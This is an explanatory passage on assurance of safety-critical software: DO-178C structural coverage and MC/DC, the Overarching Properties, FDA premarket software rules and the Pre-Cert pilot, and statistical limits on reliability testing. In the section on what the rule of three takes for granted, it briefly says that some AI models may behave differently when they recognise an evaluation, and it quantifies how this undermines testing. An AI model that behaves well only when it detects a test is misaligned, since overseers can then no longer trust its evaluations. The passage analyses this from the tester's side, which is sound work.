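Once the tests exist, developers measure the tests' structural coverage, except at Level D, where the tests only have to cover the high-level requirements. At Level C, the tests must also run every statement in the code. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

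The fire software has a decision with three conditions. It releases the gas if the system is armed and there is either smoke or heat. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Armed? | Smoke? | Heat? | Release the gas? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the system is armed, and the outcome changes, so arming matters. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for smoke, and tests 3 and 4 for heat.

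Suppose the programmer misunderstood the heat sensor and reversed its signal, so that the program treats a cold hold as a hot one. Tests 1 and 2 would still pass, and they would satisfy Level B for this decision because they produce both possible outcomes. But in test 3 the program would release the gas into a cold hold with no smoke, and in test 4 it would not release it into a hot one. MC/DC requires testers to try these cases without trying every combination. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but eleven well-chosen tests can be enough.

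In real code, the same sensor may appear twice in one decision, and then testers can't change one condition while holding the other fixed. DO-178C officially allows a looser form of MC/DC that handles many such cases. Pothon observes that people argue more about what MC/DC means than about how it helps to find errors.

Rushby identifies three purposes that MC/DC can serve. The most obvious is thorough testing. Another is to make developers write detailed requirements, because tests taken from the requirements can exercise all the code only if the requirements have nearly the same branches as the code. If the requirement said only "release the gas when there is a fire", a tester could not tell from it that tests 2 and 4 were needed.

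The third purpose is to find code that should not be there. For example, the programmer might have reused a program from an older aircraft and left in instructions for a second gas bottle. The new aircraft has one bottle and the requirements include no second one, so no test runs those instructions and the coverage measurement shows a gap. Developers have to explain the gap. They may have missed a test or a requirement, or they may need to remove the code. If they want to keep it for another version of the aircraft, they must show that nobody can switch it on by accident. Engineers worry about such leftovers because code that looks unreachable sometimes runs in circumstances nobody foresaw.

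DO-178C makes clear that only tests based on requirements count toward coverage. Otherwise a tester could notice the instructions for the second bottle in the code and write a test just to run them. Coverage would reach 100% and nobody would ask why the instructions were there. Testing also works as a form of inspection, because the tests come from the requirements but coverage is measured on the code, and someone has to go back and read the code wherever there is a gap.

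A condition missing from the code leaves no gap in coverage, just as the sterilizer's forgotten restart routine left none. If the programmer forgot the heat sensor, tests 1, 2 and 3 would pass and would fully cover the shorter decision. Test 4 would catch the mistake, but only because the requirement includes heat.

### The missing argument

Rushby had to work out the purposes of MC/DC because DO-178B does not state them. This makes it hard for a company to adopt a new method, since it must show that the method meets the "intent" of the objective it replaces. For example, a tool that generates tests from the code might easily achieve full coverage and, in one sense, test the program thoroughly, but it would not force anyone to write better requirements or explain leftover code. Rushby warns that accepting a substitute that serves only one purpose could weaken the standard without anyone noticing.

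The standard as a whole has the same gap. It lists the evidence to produce, but not the reasons why that evidence would show that the software is safe. The committee for revision C had instructions to write a rationale for every objective. According to Pothon, the rationale came too late to settle the committee's debates, and it went into a companion document. Holloway and Graydon report that members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less about why, and least of all about why an objective should apply at one level and not another.

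In 2012 C. Michael Holloway, a NASA engineer, began trying to reconstruct the argument behind DO-178C as an assurance case. His *Making the Implicit Explicit* called the standard "mostly rationale-free". He and Patrick Graydon stuck to the standard's own words rather than guessing. Often they could find no reason why meeting a group of objectives should be enough, so they wrote down only that it was.

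At Level D, the main argument rests on only two claims: the high-level requirements properly reflect what the aircraft needs from the software, and the finished program meets those requirements. Most of the other objectives give people reasons to believe these claims. In an early sorting of the 71 objectives for Level A, Holloway put 21 under correctness, 36 under confidence and 14 under background. He put statement coverage under confidence because a program can be correct even if the tests skip some of its lines, but such tests give less reason to believe it is correct.

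The final version also puts the low-level requirements and the source code in the argument about confidence. This was a judgement. An early draft had put the low-level requirements in the main argument, and several experts on the standard agreed with the change. If they are right, the central claim in aviation is about what the finished program does, and developers inspect its design and code because tests alone don't justify enough confidence in that claim.

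The reconstruction also showed how much DO-178C depends on safety work done outside it. The standard assumes that correct software is safe, which is reasonable only if separate safety engineers have found the hazards, set the right level and written good requirements. If they get these wrong, developers can follow every rule and still faithfully implement a dangerous design, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Holloway and Graydon also found no objective that directly requires developers to show that their requirements are complete. Some assessors may ask for this anyway, which could help explain why companies report such different amounts of work to win approval.

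Holloway and Graydon thought the overall argument was generally adequate, provided that the safety engineers do their job. They could not tell whether the detailed steps were adequate without seeing a real project. Aviation's safety record is good evidence that the whole arrangement works, but it doesn't show which objectives are responsible, so it is hard to tell which ones a new kind of software would not need.

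### The Overarching Properties

The FAA had meanwhile begun looking for a simpler way to approve new technology. As part of an effort to streamline approval, it invited experts to a workshop in December 2015 and asked them to reduce the existing objectives for software, electronic hardware and whole systems to a small common set. The group produced three Overarching Properties, which Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets out in their final form:

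- Intent means that the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete. It must cover the needs of everyone with a say in the product, including the safety engineers and regulators.
- Correctness means that the product does what the description says, under all foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity means that anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm. In 2017 the group still called this property acceptability.

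For the fire software, intent would cover whether smoke and heat are the right things to detect, and correctness would cover whether the program responds to them properly. Innocuity would cover the leftover instructions for a second bottle, which could stay if the developers showed they were harmless. This would make it easier to reuse software that does more than a particular aircraft needs.

When the FAA presented the properties to the public in September 2016, reactions ranged, in Holloway's words, from "madder than a wet hen" to "ready and rarin' to go". People doubted that companies and regulators would have the training to use such broad rules, that different assessors would apply them consistently, that anyone could oversee the results, and that the approach would save money. Tammy Reeve of the engineering firm Patmos belonged to the group, and the firm's account, *Overarching Properties*,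 adds that several foreign regulators were unsure whether they could recognize the method. An aircraft maker that sells worldwide would gain little from an approval that other countries did not accept.

There was also confusion about what the properties would replace. Patmos thought they might replace DO-178C and the equivalent documents for hardware and systems, or at least make them much more flexible. Holloway insists that they would only offer an alternative. A company could keep using DO-178C, or even name it as the process it intends to use to show that its product has the three properties.

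Holloway admits that nobody has proved the three properties sufficient. He has challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three but should not fly, and nobody had done so by 2019. This is weaker support than it seems, because intent already covers every need that a regulator or safety engineer identifies, so almost any flaw someone thinks of will count as a failure of intent. The hard part is showing that a real product has the properties. The group spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for this, but the criteria proved deficient in European case studies, and the group turned to written arguments instead.

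By 2025 the properties' supporters were still answering sceptics. In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway reply that the properties restate old principles in simpler terms, and that other industries could adopt them with small changes. They answer the objection that the properties are too abstract by citing more than a dozen case studies, including drones, code-generating tools, and a control system analysed at both Level A and Level D. In one study of a machine-learned battery monitor, researchers could establish innocuity but not fully show intent or correctness, because they could not show that the data were representative enough.

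The case studies show that engineers can organize evidence this way and that doing so can reveal gaps, but they do less to address the worries about training and consistency. Several of the researchers helped to develop the properties, and the paper does not report that any regulator approved a product on this basis. Daw and Holloway themselves say that the properties don't suit a checklist approach. A company must justify its objectives as well as its methods, and someone at the regulator must be able to judge the argument. If assessors already disagree about a detailed list like DO-178C, they could well disagree more about three properties stated in a sentence each.

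As of 2025, the properties were not official guidance, and researchers were still exploring them as a basis for approval. The FAA has never treated DO-178 as the only route to approval, so in principle a company can propose the properties, but it would have to persuade the agency case by case.

Developers need to show the three properties only when they seek approval, which seems to shift the focus to the finished product. Holloway explains why evidence about the process would still be needed. He imagines an oracle called Quinn whose answers are always true. If Quinn confirmed that a product had all three properties, a regulator could approve it without knowing anything about how it was built. Without Quinn, the regulator has to rely on imperfect evidence. For all but unrealistically simple products, there is no trustworthy way to compare the finished program directly with the top-level description,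 so developers still have to check each step between them.

### How far aviation moved toward outputs

The clearest move toward outputs came at Level D. DO-178B required developers of Level D software to produce low-level requirements and source code, although the rules required almost no checking of either. DO-178C no longer requires either as evidence. Pothon explains that this makes it easier to use commercial software when the vendor won't share its code. Drug companies can do much the same under GAMP. The change also helps with software that has no readable rules in its code. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that machine-learned software can meet the Level D objectives, despite "major incompatibilities" with traditional development.

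The change is incomplete, though, because Level D developers must still be able to regenerate and modify the software. Pothon points out that this is difficult without the source code. The committee had to add an explanation that developers may need to keep the code even though they don't have to submit it.

DO-178C also gives more guidance to companies that want credit for how software has performed in service. They must show that the earlier use resembles the planned use, that they know which version was running, and that someone reliably recorded the problems. The more credit they want, the more service history they need, but the standard does not say how many hours are enough. Relying on service history is output-based assurance, although it depends on good records. According to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, developers must now also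 show that tests have exercised the connections between parts of a program, where analysis on paper was once enough.

At Level A, the rules came to require closer examination of the software itself. Compilers sometimes add instructions that don't correspond to anything in the source code, so reading the source would not reveal them. DO-178B mentioned this problem, but many people misunderstood the passage. DO-178C made checking such instructions a separate objective and extended the check to instructions added by other tools that help build the finished program. The supplement on formal methods also lets developers replace some test evidence with mathematical proof, which again requires closer study of the design.

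Regulators therefore relaxed their demands for design evidence only for aircraft software whose failure would be minor. Developers of this software, classed as Level D, can now get approval without showing the regulator any source code, but those working at Level A must account even for instructions that the compiler added.

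## How the rules for software inside medical devices changed

Device makers choose their own methods, and FDA does not give them a list of objectives like DO-178's. FDA checks their work in two ways. For many devices, the maker must send the agency a premarket submission, documents that reviewers read before the device goes on sale. The maker must also follow FDA's rules on designing and building devices, and investigators can visit to examine records that the maker never submitted.

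An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse types on a keypad. An FDA reviewer might read the pump's requirements, a hazard analysis and some test reports. The source code and the notes from the programmers who checked it would normally stay at the company.

### Which software FDA reviews

Congress gave FDA its main powers over medical devices in 1976, when few of them contained software. In 1987, the agency issued a draft policy on which programs it meant to regulate. According to *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, the draft exempted general-purpose products, programs that licensed practitioners made for their own practice, and programs for teaching or non-clinical research. It also exempted programs that left room for "competent human intervention". A program that suggested a dose to a doctor could therefore be exempt if the doctor had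 a real chance to catch a mistake, but a program that controlled a drug pump by itself could not. FDA repeated the policy in a second draft in 1989.

Some companies still did not realize that they were making medical devices. *FDA-HIMA Conference on Regulation of Software* (Horn, 1991) describes a meeting that FDA held with manufacturers that October. Horn wrote that makers of blood bank software had been surprised to learn that a database for tracking donations was a device, and that about a third of them had been shut down. This is one attendee's account, but it suggests how new the rules were to these companies.

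### Clearance by similarity

For most devices that FDA reviews, the maker files a notification called a 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker argues that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate, instead of proving from scratch that it is safe. By 1988, FDA had reviewed roughly 36,000 devices and modifications, and the congressional audit office, GAO, found that 94% had reached the market this way. The other 6% had gone through premarket approval, which requires stronger evidence of safety and effectiveness.

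To be equivalent, a new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technology, or its maker must show that the new technology is as safe and effective and does not raise different questions of safety. FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*, a memo to reviewers on how to apply the test, describes the process as "very complex".

Software makes it even harder to judge whether a new device is equivalent to an old one. Suppose an old pump limits the flow with a mechanical valve and a new one does it with a program. Both have the same purpose and may give the same readings on a test bench. But Kevin Fu, a computer scientist then at the University of Massachusetts, doubted that such devices are really equivalent, because they can fail in different ways. His paper *Trustworthy Medical Device Software* (2011), written for an Institute of Medicine workshop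 on the 510(k) process, points out that a small error in a manufactured part usually has a small effect, while a small error in a program can have a huge one. A radiation machine that delivers the right dose at settings of 20 and 40 may still deliver the wrong dose at 32.

A reviewer also has trouble telling how much two programs have in common, because they may behave alike in every test without sharing any code, or contain the same fault even though they look different to the user. Fu asked when a software flaw in a recalled predicate should count as evidence of the same flaw in the new device, and found no clear answer in the rules. While discussing radiation equipment at a meeting in 2010, a former head of FDA's device centre wondered "where they got the first predicate for software".

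### The first instructions for reviewers

In 1991, FDA gave its reviewers guidance that sorted computer-controlled devices by how badly they could hurt someone. Horn's example of a minor risk was a machine for measuring urinary function, made of a funnel, a flask, a scale and a computer. His example of a major risk was the unit that reprograms a pacemaker from outside the body.

For the urine machine, Horn expected FDA to accept a detailed development plan and sound methods for controlling changes and validating the software. For the pacemaker programmer, reviewers would examine all the validation results, demand a thorough hazard analysis and challenge many details. So the maker of the low-risk device mainly had to submit evidence about its process, while the maker of the high-risk device also had to submit test results. Investigators would later visit to check whether the company was doing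 what it had promised.

Horn noticed that FDA refused to approve any particular method. The agency said this let it accept new methods as they were shown to work. Horn thought it also let FDA reject anything while leaving the company to take the blame if something went wrong.

Deciding each device's "level of concern" also caused trouble. In a Federal Register notice (1996), FDA admitted that the process had confused both its own reviewers and the industry. The agency replaced the instructions with its *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (1998), hoping that more companies would send complete files the first time.

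### What makers must do themselves

Since June 1997, a regulation has required makers to validate the software in their medical devices. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) explains how to do this. It covers the maker's own work, not the contents of a submission to FDA, and gives design inspection a large role.

FDA called source code reviews "a very effective means to detect errors" before anyone runs the program. It wanted makers to compare the code with the detailed design and their own coding rules, and to record what they found. It said that people who had not written the software should do the checking where possible, and that testers should work from the code as well as the specification, covering more of the code when the risk is higher.

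For most products, FDA's minimum was to test both outcomes of every decision in the code. Aviation requires this only for Levels A and B, so on paper FDA expected more thorough testing of an ordinary device than aviation regulators expect of Level C software. But this minimum is only a recommendation, and the device maker decides how to apply it.

FDA also stressed retesting after changes, because most of the software recalls it had studied came from changes made after a product went on sale. A programmer who alters the pump's keypad routine should also retest functions the change wasn't meant to affect, such as the alarm for an empty syringe.

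### From three levels of concern to two levels of documents

FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (2005) kept three levels. The level was Major if a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, Moderate if it could cause a minor injury, and Minor if it was unlikely to cause any injury. Harm through another person's actions also counted. If a monitor showed the wrong heart rate and a doctor therefore gave the wrong drug, the monitor's software was Major. FDA had become less willing to assume that a competent human would catch the mistake.

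The maker had to set the level as if the device had no safeguards. A pump with a separate valve to stop overdoses would still be rated Major. This was stricter than the practice in aviation, where safety engineers can sometimes justify a lower software level by adding a backup.

FDA also told makers to assume that the software would fail, and to rate the risk by how much harm the failure would cause. Pump motors wear out at different times, so an engineer can test many of them and estimate how often they break. But a programming fault is in every copy of the software, and it causes a failure whenever the software receives the inputs that trigger it. FDA concluded that traditional statistics could not give the probability of such a failure.

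FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) replaced the three levels with two, Basic and Enhanced. A device needs Enhanced documentation if a software fault could create a probable risk of death or serious injury, again judged before counting any safeguards. The word "probable" excludes purely hypothetical risks. Other devices need only Basic documentation, though FDA generally expects Enhanced documentation for certain groups, such as devices that screen donated blood.

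| What the maker submits | Minor (2005) | Moderate (2005) | Major (2005) | Basic (2023) | Enhanced (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard or risk analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software requirements | Summary | In full | In full | In full | In full |
| Diagram of the software's structure | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed design | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Records of the development process | Version history | Version history and summary of plans | Version history, summary and some full plans | Version history and summary of plans | Version history, summary and some full plans |
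| Tests | Plan and results for the software's functions | Full tests of the whole system; description of tests on parts | Full tests of the parts and the whole | Full tests of the whole system; summary of tests on parts | Full tests of the parts and the whole |
| List of known faults left in | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source code | No | No | No | No | No |

Neither list includes source code. The closest item is the detailed design, which describes how the program carries out each requirement. FDA can ask for more during a review, but a reviewer following these lists will usually judge the program without reading its code.

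The 2023 change relaxed some rules and tightened others. The maker of a device that could cause only a minor injury no longer has to submit the detailed design, although it must still keep one. But the maker of a device that is unlikely to hurt anybody now has to submit full requirements, a diagram, a list of known faults and an account of how it developed the software.

If Horn was right, makers of the lowest-risk devices mainly submitted plans and methods to FDA in 1991. In 2005 FDA asked them for test results and hardly any process records, and in 2023 it asked for both.

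### IEC 62304

Makers can now leave out some of those process records if they use IEC 62304, an international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. It covers planning, risk management, version control, and changes after release. The standard sorts software into three safety classes, which don't match FDA's two levels.

Under the 2023 guidance, instead of submitting its plans and procedures, a maker can submit a declaration that it followed the relevant parts of IEC 62304. For the pump, the reviewer would then see a statement that the company controls its software versions properly, but not the documents that describe how. The maker must still submit its risk analysis, requirements and test reports.

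This saves reviewers from rereading similar procedures, and it gives companies the recognized method that Horn found missing in 1991. But reviewers also see less of the evidence directly, since the declaration is a company's statement about its own process. Fu noted that the standard governs how a company develops software but does not supply the requirements, where many faults begin.

### Assurance cases for infusion pumps

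Infusion pumps had caused enough harm by 2010 that FDA took a new approach, issuing draft guidance that asked makers to include an assurance case in their submissions. It finalized the guidance in 2014. Each maker was to write its own argument and attach the evidence, whereas Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct the argument behind DO-178C.

An assurance case starts with a claim, such as "the pump is safe enough for its intended use in a hospital". The maker divides this into smaller claims about specific hazards, explains why the smaller claims together support the main one, and backs each with evidence. Fu described a pump that recorded one press of a key as two, so 20 millilitres became 200. For this hazard, a maker might claim that the keypad counts each press once and that the pump refuses doses above a limit. The evidence could include a review of the keypad code, tests with worn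 keys, and a trial in which nurses enter doses in a hurry.

Reviewers could then look for weak reasoning as well as missing documents. Fu reported a remark made at a workshop on infusion pumps that the 510(k) process was mostly a checklist, which gives less assurance as devices become more complex. A reviewer who has an argument to examine can go beyond confirming that the file contains a test report and ask whether the report supports the claim, and whether anyone has dealt with a hazard that the maker left out.

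But an assurance case can miss a danger if it makes the wrong claims, even when the evidence for them is good. In another of Fu's examples, a health worker programmed an implanted drug pump to give a dose every 20 minutes instead of every 20 hours, 60 times the intended rate. The screen had labelled the hours and minutes ambiguously. The patient passed out while driving, crashed and later died. A maker could truthfully have claimed, with excellent test results, that the pump always delivered what the user entered. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to notice that this claim didn't cover mistakes in entering the dose.

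### Fu's case for outcomes and for better design

Fu wanted the FDA to extend this way of thinking to all device software. He argued that rules should specify outcome measures instead of technology. The maker would set meaningful goals for its device and have to prove that the device met them.

His example was FDA's advice to keep software up to date. Routine updates make sense on a desktop computer that a technician uses to service defibrillators, even if one occasionally stops the computer from working. On the defibrillator itself, a failed update could make it impossible to restart a patient's heart. A rule requiring updates would treat both machines alike, but a rule requiring the defibrillator to be ready in an emergency would make the manufacturer weigh the risks.

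In the same paper, Fu recommended that makers avoid programming languages that do little to catch mistakes, such as C, and use static analysis, in which a tool searches the code for likely faults without running it. These tools look for errors such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the space reserved for it can hold. One pump in his paper shut down after a buffer overflow, and the patient received too little of the drug and suffered brain death.

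These proposals fit together. Fu recommended static analysis to engineers and outcome measures to policymakers. A regulator could demand proof that a pump will not stop without warning, and the company could use static analysis as part of that proof. Fu did not expect testing to supply all of it. He cited a report from a federal research programme which suggested that devices might already be too complicated for testing to be the main source of confidence. His outcome rules would therefore still lead many companies to inspect their designs.

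Fu cared most about requirements. "Pressing start button begins primary infusion" describes a function that a tester can easily confirm, while "Stop delivery if dose exceeds patient's prescription" describes what the patient needs from the whole system. Fu thought device makers wrote too few requirements of the second kind, and that companies building aircraft software took them more seriously. For example, he knew of no public specification that forbade a heart patient's home monitor from being able to reprogram the implant, so malicious software could use the monitor to switch off the patient's treatment without breaking any published requirement.

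He recognized that FDA would need good data on how devices perform to apply his outcome rules, but he found that hospitals and manufacturers greatly underreported software problems. If a regulator sets a goal for a new pump's accident rate, it cannot tell from poor records whether the pump met it.

### The Pre-Cert pilot

In 2017, FDA began to explore the opposite approach, called precertification or Pre-Cert, in which it would judge the developer and review less of each product. The approach was meant for companies that make software such as medical apps, which they may update many times a year. Much of a submission describes how the company works, so FDA questioned the need to read the same description for every app. Instead, it would assess the company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence". If the company passed, its products would get a shorter review, and FDA would monitor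 how they performed after release.

FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reports that the agency limited the pilot to nine participants because a federal paperwork law would have required separate approval to put the same questions to ten or more. FDA visited companies, held remote meetings and collected about 250 possible measures of their work, such as complaints, defects and how often they had to withdraw a new release. It learned more from measures that showed whether a company's processes worked over time than from reading its written procedures alone.

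FDA then tested whether an appraisal could replace part of a submission. Its staff first took products they had already reviewed and replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of the appraisal. High-level summaries "prompted more questions than they answered", especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. FDA concluded that reviewers needed either a short statement that the company had passed, which they would accept without looking further, or a detailed report they could examine.

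For new products, FDA planned to build a mock package from the appraisal and a shortened review, and compare it with the ordinary review of the same product. Every real decision still came from the ordinary review, so the experiment put no patients at risk. But FDA could use only products on its De Novo route, which is for new types of device with no predicate, and few were available. Any special conditions it set for one of them would also have bound later devices of the same type, including those from companies outside the pilot. FDA also could not require participants to supply more information than existing law did.

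FDA set no fixed criteria for the early appraisals because it did not want to settle the design too soon, so the results were too vague to support decisions. The agency also found that an appraisal could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, it could not yet say when an appraisal alone would be enough. It ended the pilot in September 2022 and said that such a system would need new legislation.

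Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer for device companies, had warned FDA early on about the limits of its legal powers. Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, quotes him as relieved that the agency had finally agreed. Thompson thought FDA had wasted years on Pre-Cert and blamed the industry for supporting it. Pre-Cert also raised a fairness problem, because a start-up has no long record to show an appraiser, however good its product is.

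Judging developers may still be a good idea despite the legal obstacles. FDA assumed that companies with consistently good processes make safe software, and the pilot was too small to test this. A test would have required comparing product failures between companies that scored well and companies that scored badly.

Nine months after closing the pilot, FDA issued its guidance on Basic and Enhanced documentation. A company with an excellent record still has to submit requirements, a risk analysis and test results for each new device that needs review.

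## What testing can prove

FDA was only partly right in 2005 when it concluded that traditional statistics could not give the probability of a software failure. Every copy of a program has the same faults, but the inputs that trigger them arrive partly by chance. If a pump mishandles one rare sequence of keystrokes, it will fail about as often as nurses type that sequence. An engineer can therefore estimate the failure rate without looking at the code, by testing the pump on a random sample of real use, but the sample has to be large.

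### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails with probability p each time somebody uses it. It passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. After n tests without a failure, the tester by convention rules out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. With more than about 30 tests, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

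Specialists in drug safety call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators want them to use it when nobody in the trials had the side effect, because seeing no cases does not mean that the risk is zero.

After 300 clean tests, a software tester has 95% confidence that the program fails less than 1% of the time. The same calculation explains why an inspector had to open about 300 bottles of intravenous fluid. The 95% means that, of the programs that fail 1% of the time or more, at most one in 20 would pass all 300 tests. It does not mean that this particular program has a 95% chance of failing less than 1% of the time, which also depends on how reliable such programs usually are. If one of the 300 tests fails and nobody changes the program, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%, and the tester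 needs about 470 tests in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

The formula doesn't depend on the program's length or how it was built. It works for both a short sterilizer program and a learned model with billions of parameters, which makes it attractive to an auditor who can see only outputs. But the auditor needs ten times as many tests to support a claim ten times stronger.

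### One in a billion

Aviation has the best-known target. In *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), the FAA asked that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable". Regulators came to read this as about one in a billion per flight hour for each such failure condition, though officially the number is only an aid to engineering judgement.

Vertical's *Understanding Aircraft System Safety Assessments* traces the number to accident records. In the 1970s, aircraft had roughly four accidents per million flying hours. Faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or four per 10 million hours. Regulators aimed to reduce that to less than one per 10 million hours. They assumed that about 100 different failures in a large aircraft could each cause a catastrophe, and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or less than one per billion hours.

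Rushby derives the target another way. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and none should occur in the fleet's lifetime, each must again be rarer than about one in a billion hours. Today's fleets are much larger, so the target is less extreme than it sounds. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a single system that only just met the target would still have about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

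By the rule of three, a tester would need 3 billion hours without a failure to support this claim. That would take one machine about 340,000 years, or 100 machines about 3,400 years each.

### What the rule takes for granted

The 3/n limit holds only if testers draw their tests from the operational profile, the range and frequency of inputs in real use. Suppose a sterilizer fails on 30% of loads of tightly wrapped hoses and never on other loads. If hoses make up 10% of real loads, it fails on 3% of real loads. But if hoses make up 1% of the test loads, it has a 41% chance of passing all 300 tests. If it passes, the tester would report a failure rate below 1%. If hoses made up 10% of the test loads, its chance of passing would be about one in 10,000.

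Testers cannot easily correct for a wrong profile afterwards. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

The tests must also be independent. If a tester runs the same 30 loads ten times each and the program always treats a given load the same way, the 270 repeats add nothing, and the upper limit is about 10%, not 1%. Failures also often cluster, because whatever makes a program fail at one moment is often still there a second later. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, therefore count a whole flight, or a whole emergency at a factory, as one test.

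Testers must be able to recognize failures. If they notice only half of them, 300 clean tests support a limit of 2% on the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their look back after 20 years, that fast computers could now simulate enormous numbers of tests. Doubts about the simulator, and about the method of deciding whether each answer is right, then matter more than the number of tests. If there is one chance in 1,000 that this method accepts a dangerous answer, a billion more tests with the same method will not reduce that chance.

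The system must also stay the same. Fixing a fault creates a different program, so strictly the count of clean tests goes back to zero, because a bad fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. Littlewood and Strigini cited evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

The rule breaks down for a system that behaves differently when tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did and as some AI models may do when they recognize an evaluation. Suppose the system detects 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only one test in ten reveals anything about real use, so 300 clean tests count as 30, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%. If it detects 99% of tests, the 300 count as three, which is almost no evidence. If it detects all of them, no number of tests gives any limit. Testers can make their tests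 harder to tell from real use or monitor the system in service, but otherwise somebody has to examine its internal workings.

### Why nobody can wait long enough

Engineers have looked for ways to avoid 340,000 years of testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), examined the main ones and concluded that none was enough.

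One approach is to test software, fix each fault and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.08% after its sixth. They made the generous assumption that each further repair would cut the failure rate by the same proportion. The program would then need 23 repairs to meet a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Finding the last of these faults alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

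Testers can also run tests faster than real time, which helps when a program rarely receives input. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for the same target. At one input an hour, testing would take about 32 years. Flight controls take in new readings ten or more times a second, so the tester saves no time. Checking that each answer is right can also take longer than producing it.

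Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. When researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Using the majority output can still improve reliability, but engineers can't calculate the improvement by multiplying the failure rates. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. Engineers could run them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, assume the failures were independent, and conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than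 it was.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a program runs without failing. If someone starts with no opinion about the program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 95% chance of surviving the next 53. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first watch it run for a billion hours without failing. Someone who starts with a strong belief in the program needs less testing, but most of their confidence comes from that belief. In one of their examples, an observer who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that the program has an even chance of surviving a million more must essentially have believed that from the start.

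They also showed that fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one military-style command and control system, nearly 12 times as much running time raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

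Highly reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. They argued that nobody could have known the switches were this reliable before they had spent years in service.

Regulators knew about the problem too. A 1992 draft of DO-178B set no numerical target for software errors because the available methods did not give results that could be trusted enough. Littlewood and Strigini took this to mean that aviation would require a very low failure rate and then accept "some other, insufficient method of certification". They were annoyed when some people later used their paper to defend DO-178's position. They replied that when the evidence falls short, society can accept a stated risk, ask less of the software or leave it out, but should not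 pretend that good practice proves the failure rate.

### Between two doses

Bridge builders can show that a bridge is safe with a few load tests, because a bridge that carries 20 tonnes and 40 tonnes will also carry 32, and one that survives 80 tonnes has a margin for error. Software testers can't reason this way, because a program can be right at 20 and 40 but wrong at 32, like Fu's radiation machine.

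Suppose the program uses one formula for doses below 32 and another for doses above 32, but the programmer forgot to handle 32 itself. At exactly 32, neither formula runs, and the machine delivers the dose left in memory from the last patient. Tests at 20 and 40 succeed without revealing the error, because they run the two formulas and not the instructions that matter at 32. Testing at 80 doesn't help either, because a larger number puts no extra strain on a program.

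Someone reading the code might see the gap at once and confirm it with a single test. A random tester would find it only by happening to pick 32. The rule of three still holds, because it doesn't depend on neighbouring inputs behaving alike, but when they don't, each test counts only as one draw from the operational profile.

### The probability of perfection

Inspection might provide evidence that testing can't. Engineers who review critical code or prove theorems about it mostly see their work as raising the chance that the program has no dangerous faults at all, not as lowering its failure rate. Bertolino and Strigini proposed quantifying that chance as the "probability of perfection". A program that matches its specification isn't necessarily "perfect" in this sense, because it must also never fail dangerously, however long people use it.

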